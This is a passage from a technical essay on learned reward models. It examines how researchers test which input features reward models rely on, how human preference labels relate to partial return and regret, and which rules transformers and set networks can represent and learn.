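They also examined two Atari games. Blurring the ball had the most consistent effect on the predicted reward in Breakout, while blurring the score display did in Seaquest. The difference came from timing, since Seaquest updates its score at the moment of the reward and Breakout updates it one step later. A network can therefore predict Seaquest's reward from a change in a few pixels, without recognizing the digits or tracking the game. When the team removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions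 stayed the same and the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

The altered rewards affected behaviour less than one would expect. In a version of the grid task with two permanent goals, the network's outputs were wrong, but an agent trained on them did about as well as one trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned about 0 and other moves earned slightly less. In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward earned an average return of 712 with the score showing and 540 without it. A change in reward therefore shows that the model uses a part of the input, but not that a policy will go wrong. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the grid reward would fail completely if the task included an object that made all the goals disappear when the agent touched it.

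Michaud and colleagues' follow-up with altered images matters as much as their gradients. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps, which include gradient and occlusion maps, to explain game-playing agents. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, as Michaud and colleagues did.

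### The same test on text

Text has no numerical values to adjust, so *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit pairs of responses that a reward model had already ranked. GPT-4o identified the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness. It then rewrote the response, focusing on those words, to make the preferred response worse or the other one better. The team counted how often each kind of rewrite reversed the reward model's preference.

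They compared three open reward models on 500 comparisons from each of three datasets, keeping only comparisons that all three models ranked the same way. On the dataset about harmful requests, one model responded differently from the other two to rewrites that made a good answer more harmful. Only that model had been trained on the dataset, so the method detected a known difference.

The rewrites sometimes inserted the phrase "the hell" into polite refusals to answer. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 of these and tested how often a reward model scored the rude version higher. The three smaller models did so in 75%, 56% and 51% of cases, and two newer models with 8 billion parameters did so in 30% and 15%. With 110 pairs, 51% and 56% are indistinguishable from chance, as expected if a model gives the phrase no consistent weight. In the model that scored 75%, the phrase usually raised the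 score. This is their cleanest test for this question because the edit is two words long and the right answer is obvious.

The results for broader attributes are harder to interpret. Whether a preference reverses depends on the original gap between the responses as well as on the edit, so a model can respond strongly to an attribute without changing its preference. Improving the rejected response reversed at least one preference for 98% of comparisons in the helpfulness dataset, but for only 39% in HelpSteer2, whose responses run to about 800 words. One edit may matter less in a long response, but the gaps may also have been wider because the team limited HelpSteer2 to pairs where one response was better on every rated aspect. A reversal also doesn't show which passages the model used, since clarity or helpfulness can belong to a whole response.

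### Reordering, longer lists and near-ties

Shuffling the numbers within each half of a LargestSum list leaves both sums unchanged, so a model that has learned the total should give the same reward before and after. After a shuffle, about half of the numbers that the 25-number model counts are the same as before. The two values of C therefore have a correlation of about 0.5, and by Sheppard's formula the model picks a different half on about a third of lists.

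Some models that compute only a partial sum pass this test. A model might add only the first half and compare the result with 12.5. Its accuracy is also exactly 75%, but shuffling within the halves never changes its answer. Swapping the two halves detects the problem, because the right answer then always reverses, while this model's answer reverses only half the time. Reordering also requires parts whose order doesn't matter, so it can't be used on most prose.

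Testing a model on longer lists can show whether its rule still works there. On a list of 100 numbers, if a model still counts only the first 13 numbers in one half and the first 12 in the other, its output has a correlation of √(25/100) = 0.5 with the true difference, and its accuracy falls to 67%. A model that counts every other number would stay at 75%, so a steady score doesn't prove that the model uses every number. A falling score doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut either, because transformers, the networks behind language models, can fail on long inputs for other reasons. A network built for exactly 50 inputs can't be tested this way.

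Near-ties are lists whose halves have almost equal sums, so the difference between the sums, D, is small. The 25-number model is right 97.5% of the time when D is 4, 69% when D is 1, and only 52% when D is 0.1. Near-ties are especially useful for finding small omissions. A model that leaves out one number is about 95% accurate on ordinary lists and never wrong when D is more than 0.5, but it is right only about 60% of the time when D is 0.1. However, a model that adds all 50 numbers with small random errors also fails on near-ties, so they are good for showing that something is wrong, but the one-number-at-a-time test is better for finding out what.

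### Recovering the weights

When the input has separate parts, a tester can estimate all the weights at once by fixing the answer at "first half", recording the model's reward on several thousand random lists, and fitting a linear regression of the rewards on the 50 numbers. The true difference gives 25 equal positive weights and 25 equal negative ones. The 25-number model gives 25 weights of zero. The model with five heavy weights gives five weights six times as large as the rest, and a model that adds correctly but with random errors gives equal weights and a poor fit. All three flawed models are right about 75% of the time, if the random errors vary as much as D does, but the regression distinguishes them. The tester can then put the estimated weights into the correlation formula to check whether they account for the model's accuracy.

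A poor linear fit does not rule out a reward based on the right total, because the reward may be a curved function of that total. In the two-unit network, the reward for "first half" is D when D is positive and 0 otherwise. Linear regression on this reward recovers equal weights but explains only about 73% of its variation, even though the reward depends only on the exact total. Plotting the reward against the fitted sum shows the bend, which random errors would not produce.

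A limited search found no published experiment that trains a reward model on synthetic comparisons of sums, counts or majorities and then tests it on conflict pairs or longer inputs. For LargestSum, Freire and colleagues report only the returns of the trained policies. Michaud and colleagues altered the inputs, but they trained their networks on reward values rather than comparisons. In 2024, *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* still named their study as the closest to its own. Tien and colleagues did use synthetic comparisons, but their rewards combine distances, forces and movements over many steps, so there is no single list of weights to check. LargestSum does have such a list, and every test here except those on longer lists needs only a trained reward model and freshly drawn random numbers.

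## Adding rewards over time, and how people compare clips

Unlike LargestSum, most tasks for agents last many steps, so the training method does some of the adding itself. Christiano and colleagues model a person's choice between two clips as

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(Σₜ r(oₜ¹, aₜ¹) − Σₜ r(oₜ², aₜ²)).

Here oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is its action, and r is the reward the network assigns to that step alone. The sum of these rewards over a clip is its partial return, so this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to partial returns.

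The network only has to learn how good each step is, and adding the step scores is exact for a clip of any length. If the scores and their zero point are right, the total for a whole episode is right too. The network also gives one reward per step, which is the form reinforcement learning needs.

A label covers a whole clip and doesn't show which steps led to it. The loss pushes up the score of every step in the preferred clip and pushes down the score of every step in the other, all with the same force, so the important steps stand out only over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' robot clips were 15 to 60 steps long. Single-step clips would remove the ambiguity, but the team found that getting the same results would have taken significantly more comparisons.

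Step scores can also work well without matching the true rewards. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

### What a sum over steps leaves out

Because the rewards for each step are added up, two clips with the same steps in a different order get the same score, whatever the network has learned. Christiano and colleagues note that their formula could be read as assuming that people don't care when things happen in a clip.

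A sum of rewards can't represent "at least once" either. Suppose a robot needs a key, so one visit to the key is better than none but two visits are no better than one. If each visit scores b, the first fact requires b to be positive and the second requires 2b to equal b. In practice the learned b would be positive, and an agent trained on the total would keep going back to the key.

A different problem arises when the reward comes only at the end, as in chess. Every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of 0, so the formula predicts that people will choose a clip of a blunder as often as a clip of a strong move.

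A sum of per-step rewards can capture some judgements that sound global. For a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target, Christiano and colleagues told labelers that being near for a while and then far for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If the reward at each step is minus the distance, a clip that spends half its time at distance 0 and half at distance 2 ties with one that stays at distance 1. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the clips average −2 and −1, so the steady clip ranks higher, in line with the instructions.

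How much a sum leaves out also depends on what the network receives at each step. Christiano and colleagues' Atari network received the last four frames, so it could detect movement. The key would not be a problem if the screen showed whether the robot was already carrying it.

### Whether people judge by partial return

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that partial return describes people's choices poorly. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

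Their alternative is regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest total reward an agent can still earn from state s. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away from the goal leave it seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2. The regret model passes the difference in regret through a sigmoid, so it predicts that people will probably choose the clip with less regret. When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues compare V* with the expected value of the chosen action, so a good decision with bad luck still has zero regret.

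They ask what could be learned from people's preferences if those preferences followed each model perfectly. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs of clips of a given length would determine which policies are best. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are optimal. The partial return model is not identifiable in several common situations.

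Error-free comparisons of single steps can fail to show which route is better. Suppose an agent can end an episode at once for a reward of −2 or take a two-step route. If each step of that route earns −0.5, the total is −1 and the route is better than ending at once. If each step earns −1.5, the total is −3 and the route is worse. Error-free labels are the same in both cases, because −0.5 and −1.5 are both higher than −2.

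Episodes of varying length are another case, and here even noisy labels don't help. A constant added to every step's reward cancels out between clips of equal length. But if each step's reward is −1 and the constant is 2, an agent that should hurry to its goal now earns 1 for every step it delays. DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks exposed this bias in imitation learning. Single-step clips also carry no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

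Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online to find out which model better describes how people compare clips. The clips showed a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and each move carried a smaller penalty that depended on the road. The team taught participants these rewards as dollar amounts and excluded people who scored poorly on a test of the rules.

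When both models used the true reward and only its scale was fitted, regret predicted held-out choices with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice people made. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. In a more direct test, which used pairs whose partial returns differed by a fixed amount, people's choices still correlated with how much each clip had improved the van's prospects, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

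The learned rewards showed a similar advantage for the regret model, which led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model when trained on between about 18 and 90 preferences. With 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. If anything, the comparison favored partial return, because the team had collected a second batch of labels solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than random driving.

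These results are evidence against the idea that people add up only the immediate rewards, but not against additive judgement in general, because regret is itself a sum over steps. A single step's regret is V*(s) − (r + V*(s′)), where s′ is the next state, and the intermediate values cancel when the steps are added. A summing reward model could therefore fit people who judge by regret, as long as its step scores included progress towards the goal. An agent maximising those scores would still behave optimally if their zero point were right. Knox and colleagues' learned rewards were weighted sums of given features of each move, which probably left little room to score progress. A neural network that receives the van's position would have more room to do so.

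### Leading people to follow a chosen rule

More recently, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the labels instead of the model. They used the same kind of delivery game, taught all participants its true rewards, and tried to lead them towards one rule for comparing clips. They then measured how well that rule predicted the labels.

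In one experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret on the screen but weren't told to use it. This isn't practical, since a developer who knew the reward wouldn't need labels, but it tests how much people's preferences can be influenced. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it. A follow-up trained people on the delivery game but collected their labels on a spaceship game. The lightest intervention changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

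The last experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. When outcomes depend on chance, regret differs from the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the change in V*, so a lucky outcome raises it. The question for this rule was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

| Intervention | Target rule | People (target group / control) | Labels closer to the rule? | Learned reward better? |
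|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Value on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
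| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| Question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

People can evidently judge by totals when they have the numbers or enough training. Rewording the question had much weaker effects, and one version meant to encourage judging by change in expected return shifted labels significantly towards regret instead.

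In the spaceship game, regret training made no difference to the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already followed regret more closely than people trained in partial return followed partial return.

Training people to use partial return in the delivery game brought their labels closer to true totals. But a model that adds rewards over time learned rewards from those labels that worked less well than the ones learned from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems above, though their conclusion that all the training interventions improved the learned reward overlooks this case.

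Most of these groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compare individual labels, and many labels came from the same person, so the p-values probably make the effects look more certain than they are. This matters less for the large effects of training and of showing the values than for the small effects of wording.

Christiano and colleagues had earlier told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip and, for Atari games, to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions push people towards judging by partial return, the sum of rewards within the clip. A reward model trained on such labels may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the labelers' own way of judging.

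### Peaks, endings and length

Regret still depends on every step, but psychological research on memory raises the possibility that people ignore most of them. Under the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moment. The length of the experience has little effect on their judgement, which is called duration neglect.

Two papers on reward learning use this research as motivation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the claim that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, list the peak-end rule among the biases that could make a person's view of one step depend on earlier ones. These citations don't show that labelers follow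 the rule. It describes how people remember their own experiences, such as pain, whereas someone comparing two-second videos of a robot is judging something they only watched and has less to remember.

Most comparison data would not show duration neglect, because the two clips have the same length. The clip with the larger total then also has the larger average, so a labeler who averages gives the same labels as one who adds. The difference matters when the agent acts in episodes of varying length. For example, thirty steps with a reward of 1 each have a larger total than ten steps with a reward of 2 each, but a smaller average.

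### A total against a peak

Suppose clip A has six steps worth 1 each, and clip B has five steps worth 0 and one worth 4. A has the higher total, 6 to 4, but a labeler who compares only the best step in each clip prefers B, 4 to 1. If a reward model that sums step scores has the true value for every step, it gives a probability of σ(−2), or about 0.12, that B is preferred, so the loss on this label is 2.13. Training on the label will therefore move the scores away from those values.

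Suppose the model is trained on this label alone and keeps a separate score for each kind of step (0, 1 and 4), all starting at zero. The loss pushes every step in B up equally, and B contains five 0s but only one 4, so the first update raises the score for a 0 five times as much as the score for a 4. An agent trained at that point would prefer to do nothing.

Other ways of dividing the credit have similar trouble. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) first estimate a score for each whole trajectory, then score each kind of step by averaging the scores of the trajectories in which it occurs. From this one comparison, their method would give a 0 and a 4 the same score, since both occur only in B.

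More comparisons correct this. If the labeler also prefers A to a clip of six 0s, the model must score a 1 higher than a 0. We can set the score for a 0 at zero and the score for a 1 at one, because both clips have six steps and the scale is arbitrary. To rank B above A, the model must then score a 4 at more than 6, for example at 7.

The same trick works when steps can be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. If these steps are scored 0, 1, 7, 43 and 259, adding the scores correctly orders any two six-step clips with different peaks, because one step at any level outweighs six at the level below. A sum can therefore imitate a maximum on clips of a fixed length, except when peaks are tied. A clip with two 4s scores higher than a clip with one, although their maximums are equal.

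It also fails on longer stretches of behaviour. The table applies the scores 0, 1 and 7 to three ways of spending 60 steps.

| Behaviour over 60 steps | True total | Peak | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on every step | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| One 4, otherwise 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| A 4 on every sixth step, otherwise 0 | 40 | 4 | 70 |

An agent trained on the learned reward would choose the last behaviour, and someone who cares about the total would lose a third of that total. Someone who cares only about the peak would be just as happy with one 4, but the learned reward ranks that behaviour far below a steady run of 1s. So the model orders both training pairs correctly but follows neither rule over a longer episode.

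A sum of step scores has more trouble capturing the "end" part of the peak-end rule than the peak. If two clips contain the same steps, but one finishes with the step of reward 4 and the other starts with it, the first ends better. The two still have equal sums under any set of step scores. Training on such pairs can't help a model distinguish them if it scores each step without using the earlier steps or the step's position in the clip.

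### Rewards with memory

Early and colleagues keep the sum but let each step's reward depend on a memory:

total = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The memory h is a short list of numbers, and δ is a learned rule for updating it at each step. Rewards that depend on h are non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action alone don't determine them. In the key example, h could record whether the robot has already picked up the key, so that only the first visit earns a reward.

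Memory also makes a maximum easy to express. Suppose h is the highest value so far and each step's reward is the increase in h. Clip A then earns a total of 1, all on its first step, and clip B earns a total of 4, all on a single step. An agent maximising this total gains nothing by repeating its peak. Any judgement of a whole clip can be written as such a sum, by making each step's reward the change in the judgement so far. With enough memory, summing therefore no longer restricts which judgements the reward can express, but the network has to learn the global part of the judgement itself.

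To train such models, Early and colleagues borrowed from multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a bag of items and the model must infer each item's contribution. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps. Their models use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next. One version predicted only the value of the whole trajectory, and the researchers then calculated step rewards from the change in its prediction, but these rewards were often poor. Their improved versions calculate a reward at each step during training and add them up.

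They tested these models on five tasks with a hidden condition. In Timer, a treasure zone gives a reward of -1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that. In Key, the treasure zone gives no reward until the agent has collected a key by visiting another zone. In Charger, the reward depends on how long the agent has spent in a charging zone. The agent's position alone is therefore not enough to determine the reward. The agents received the model's memory as an extra input, since otherwise they couldn't have known, for example, whether they had the key. Agents trained with the learned rewards and memories performed as well as agents with access to the true ones, and sometimes better.

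These experiments are good evidence that a network can learn history-dependent rewards from labels on whole trajectories. But the labels were exact totals from a known rule, which carry much more information than comparisons, and the researchers knew that a memory of two numbers would be enough. The experiments therefore don't show whether people judge this way.

Kim and colleagues' Preference Transformer, which learns from comparisons, also lets steps have different weights. It gives each step a reward that depends on the clip up to that point and a weight that depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so a clip's score is a weighted average of its rewards. In the example above, the model could prefer B by putting nearly all of B's weight on the step worth 4, without inflating that step's reward.

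The researchers themselves labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs of clips per task. They compared their model with two that use a plain sum, one scoring each step separately and one using an LSTM. The table shows averages over the tasks in each group, with eight runs per task. For the maze and walking tasks, a score of 100 is roughly expert level. For the robot-arm tasks, the score is the success rate.

| Tasks | Plain sum, no memory | Plain sum, LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
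|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. Kim and colleagues also used 300 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do double backflips. An agent trained on a reward without memory failed to learn them, which makes sense, since you can't tell from a single moment how many times the robot has turned.

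It is less clear that the weights explain Preference Transformer's success. It differs from the LSTM in network type as well as weighting. It also did well on synthetic labels based on plain totals, which count every moment equally and so don't require unequal weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to history gave the agent a more helpful reward in that case. The model's success is therefore not by itself evidence that people weight moments unequally.

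The two plain-sum models did much worse with human labels than with synthetic ones, and people often disagreed with the synthetic labels. This suggests people use something besides immediate reward, though ordinary inconsistency in their labels would also hurt the models. In the example Kim and colleagues give, the person took into account which way the maze robot was heading, and the program that made the synthetic labels did not. This looks more like Knox and colleagues' regret than a peak rule. The learned weights did rise sharply at important moments, such as a turn towards the goal or a fall onto the robot's back, but the published examples are a few selected clips.

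Kim and colleagues also drop the weights when they train the agent, which maximises the sum of the step rewards as usual. Suppose Preference Transformer scored the steps in the example at 1 and 4 and used its weights to predict, correctly, that the labeler would choose B. An agent trained on those step rewards would still favour A's behaviour, because A's rewards sum to 6 and B's sum to 4.

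## What kinds of network can add up a whole input

A reward model that takes in a whole list or response without DRLHP's sum over steps must do the adding internally. This raises three separate questions: whether any setting of the network's weights computes the rule, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the learned rule still works on inputs longer than those in training.

### How much of the input each part must read

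Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied the first question for an early kind of neural network in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). A perceptron, as they defined it, evaluates many yes-or-no facts about its input, called predicates, and outputs yes if their weighted sum passes a threshold. The order of a rule is the smallest k for which some perceptron computes it using predicates that each depend on at most k inputs.

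The table gives the order of several rules for n inputs that are each 0 or 1, with S for the number of ones.

| Rule | Answer is yes if | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | S − n/2 > 0 | 1 |
| All inputs are 1 | S − n + 1/2 > 0 | 1 |
| Exactly k inputs are 1 (k from 1 to n − 1) | 1/2 − (S − k)² > 0 | 2 |
| Parity | S is odd | n |
| Connectedness | The black squares of a picture form one piece | No fixed bound |

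Majority has order 1 because each term in the sum S involves a single input. Squaring S produces products of two inputs, so "exactly k" has order 2. The order required for connectedness grows with the size of the picture.

A perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its predicates reads every input. Suppose a perceptron computes parity with predicates that each read at most k of the n inputs. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, so averaging the perceptron's weighted sum over all reorderings gives a sum that still computes parity and depends only on S, the number of inputs that are 1. This sum is a polynomial in S of degree at most k. As S goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. Only a polynomial of degree n or more can do that, so k must be n.

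A comparison of totals is therefore among the easiest global rules to represent. The policy in LargestSum needs only the sign of D, the difference between the sums of the two halves, and each term of D involves one number. The reward model needs (2a − 1)D, where a is the agent's answer, so each term involves one number and the answer, which corresponds to order 2 whether the list has 50 numbers or 5,000. But a sum over only half of the numbers has the same order, so low order doesn't make a network more likely to learn the full sum.

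### Adding first and transforming afterwards

*Deep Sets* (2017) describes a network built around a sum. It computes

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where the sum runs over the items x in the input X. One network, φ, turns each item into a number or a list of numbers. A second network, ρ, turns the sum of these into the output. For a total, both can leave their input unchanged.

Only rules that ignore the order of the items can have this form. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that every such rule has exactly this form if the items come from a countable set, such as the whole numbers. It also reports that if the items can be any real numbers and the input always has the same size, the form can approximate every continuous rule that ignores order as closely as desired. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) distinguishes rules that have such a form at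 all from rules that have one with continuous φ and ρ. This matters in practice because ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions.

The hard part of computing parity can be ρ, the step that follows the sum. With φ(x) = x, the sum is the number of ones, and ρ has to switch its answer every time that number goes up by one. A maximum can also be computed with a simple sum and a harder second step. With the step scores of 0, 1, 7, 43 and 259 described earlier, a sum over six steps imitates a maximum except when peaks are tied. A suitable ρ removes the exception by mapping sums from 1 to 6 to a peak of 1, sums from 7 to 42 to a peak of 2, and so on. DRLHP's clip score has no ρ, so it can't remove the exception this way.

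LargestSum doesn't quite meet the condition, because moving a number from one half to the other can change the answer. Labeling each number by its half solves the problem, since φ can then return x for the first half and −x for the second. Order usually matters in prose too, but no simple label solves the problem there.

Because the same φ processes every item, a Deep Sets network can't skip the last ten numbers in a list unless the labels identify them. It could still learn to ignore all numbers below 0.5. So the design rules out shortcuts based on position but not those based on value.

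### Attention takes averages

Most reward models for language are transformers, which combine parts of their input through a mechanism called attention. A typical one reaches its score in four steps:

1. Each token, a word or piece of a word, becomes a list of numbers called a vector. A positional encoding adds information about where the token is.
2. An attention head gives every token a relevance score aᵢ and converts the scores to weights, e^(aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ). The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head returns the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, after a linear transformation.
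3. The model adds this average to the current token's own vector and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. It repeats steps 2 and 3 in each layer.
4. A linear layer turns the last token's final vector into the reward.

In the usual design, the model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, a restriction called causal masking. Only at the last token can it use the whole response, so it computes the reward there.

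If an attention head gives all n items equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/n, and the result is the mean. The mean and the sum can rank lists of different lengths differently. Three items of 0.5 have a larger sum than two items of 0.6 (1.5 versus 1.2) but a smaller mean (0.5 versus 0.6). For lists of equal length, such as the halves in LargestSum, the sum and the mean give the same ranking.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) shows, by duplicating an input, that an attention layer without positional information cannot compute a total. Writing a list twice doubles its total but leaves the average unchanged, so the layer gives the same output for both versions. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a whole transformer cannot count if it has neither positional encodings nor causal masking. Duplication doesn't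 change proportions, such as the share of sentences that contain an error, so they don't have this problem.

A transformer with positional information can recover the total, but it has to combine the mean with the length. One way is to put a special token at the start. If n items sum to S, equal attention over the special token and the items yields S/(n + 1) for the items and 1/(n + 1) for the special token. Dividing the first by the second gives S.

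A classifier checking whether a single list's total S exceeds 1.3 doesn't need to divide. It only needs to test whether S/(n + 1) − 1.3/(n + 1) is positive, which takes a weighted sum. A reward model can't do this to compare two lists of different lengths, because it scores each list separately. Its scores have to rise with the total in the same way at every length.

### What transformers can represent

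The oldest limits come from *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019). Its strongest theorem covers transformers with hard attention, in which each head copies the single most relevant item instead of averaging over items. The theorem assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as inputs get longer, but it allows weights of any size and any functions between layers. For any such transformer, a small fraction of a long input can be fixed so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining items, however many there are. The transformer therefore can't compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) on long inputs, because parity depends on every item.

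The same argument rules out computing a majority. Fixing a tenth of the inputs doesn't determine which value is more common, and neither does adding a bounded number of further inputs when thousands remain. Transformers therefore need ordinary (soft) attention, which can average across the input, to compare totals on long inputs.

Hahn proves that in a soft-attention transformer with fixed weights and smooth operations between layers, changing one symbol other than the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by the input length n. For parity, this means that cross-entropy, the loss that measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, approaches its chance level as inputs get longer, but accuracy need not. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) gives explicit weights for a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy at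 any length, although its confidence falls towards that of a coin toss. Similarly, a reward model could order every pair correctly but by ever smaller margins, so that its Bradley–Terry loss stays close to the 0.69 that comes from guessing.

An influence of 1/n per item is exactly right for a mean, but the difference between two lists' means typically shrinks as the lists get longer. The means of two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 typically differ by about 0.08 when each list has 25 numbers, and by about 0.008 when each has 2,500. A reward based on the mean still ranks the lists correctly, but it needs a larger multiplier on longer lists to predict preferences with equal confidence.

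*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) shows that one layer with one head can compute majority by averaging the votes and subtracting a half, with a small correction from the positional encoding. It also proves that no one-layer transformer can compute parity at all lengths, even with exact arithmetic, any fixed number of heads and any positional encoding. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of votes that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all possible inputs. For a one-layer transformer reading n votes, average sensitivity can grow only slightly faster than √n, while for parity it equals n. With 51 votes, it is about 5.7 for majority and 51 for parity.

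Transformers with more layers can compute parity. Two layers are enough under some less realistic assumptions, such as a positional encoding that depends on the input's length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that computes parity with soft attention and a positional encoding that doesn't depend on length. So a small transformer with the right weights can compute even the hardest global rule in this family.

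The size of the vectors also limits how well a network can count many kinds of token at once. Yehudai and colleagues study a task where the model must report how often the last token appears in the input. If the vectors have at least as many coordinates as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own coordinate, and equal attention produces a histogram of the input, so one layer is enough. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of coordinates, tokens must share coordinates, and on some inputs this method's error grows at least as fast as √n.

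A second method works with much smaller vectors. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and the feed-forward network converts 1/c to c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward network with one hidden layer of ReLU units can do this conversion only if its width grows in proportion to the input length. Finding how often the most frequent token appears is even harder. A one-layer transformer can do it only if the product of its vector size, number of heads and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to the vocabulary size or the input length, whichever is smaller.

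A network needs much less space to represent a single total than a histogram. If one coordinate of each token's vector holds that token's value, attending equally to all tokens averages the values, regardless of vocabulary size. The limits on counting therefore matter more for judging which error an essay makes most often than for judging how many points it earns, provided the model has already worked out the points.

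### Information lost on the way to the last token

To compute a total, a network must also give every item the same weight, and the structure of a transformer doesn't guarantee this. If two layers each take an equal average over a token and everything before it, and pass on nothing else, then with three items the last token's output is 11/18 of the first item plus 5/18 of the second and 2/18 of the third. The first item counts most because it also contributes to every earlier average. With these weights, (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) scores higher than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although its total is smaller.

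Barbero and colleagues prove a general bound on how much an input token can influence the final output. The influence is at most proportional to a sum over all paths through the layers from that token to the last token, with each path weighted by the attention along it. The proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input and replaces each normalisation step, which rescales the vectors, with a constant. Earlier tokens have more paths, but an upper bound doesn't show that trained models favour them. Real transformers also add each token's own vector back in at every layer, so one layer can compute an equal average and later layers can leave it unchanged.

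Their other main result is that repeating an input's last token changes the final vector less and less as the input gets longer, provided the effect of the positional encoding fades with distance. Once the change is smaller than the rounding error, the model can't distinguish the two inputs. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the change was close to the limit of machine precision for strings of about 50 ones. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied.

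Rounding affects means too. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the gap between neighbouring values from 0.5 to 1 is about 0.004. If a model stores a mean in one such number, changing one item by 0.5 moves the mean by less than that gap once there are more than 128 items. Unless the model spreads the information over several coordinates, it will fail to resolve near-ties in long lists, even if its weights are perfect.

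### Whether training finds the rule

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) argue that parity is hard to learn because its solutions are isolated. They prove that if a transformer computes a rule whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to length, tiny random changes to its weights cause large changes in its output on long inputs. The theorem covers transformers without causal masking whose vectors have more than 12 times as many coordinates as the transformer has layers. It holds in the limit of very long random inputs, and the random changes don't alter the positional encodings.

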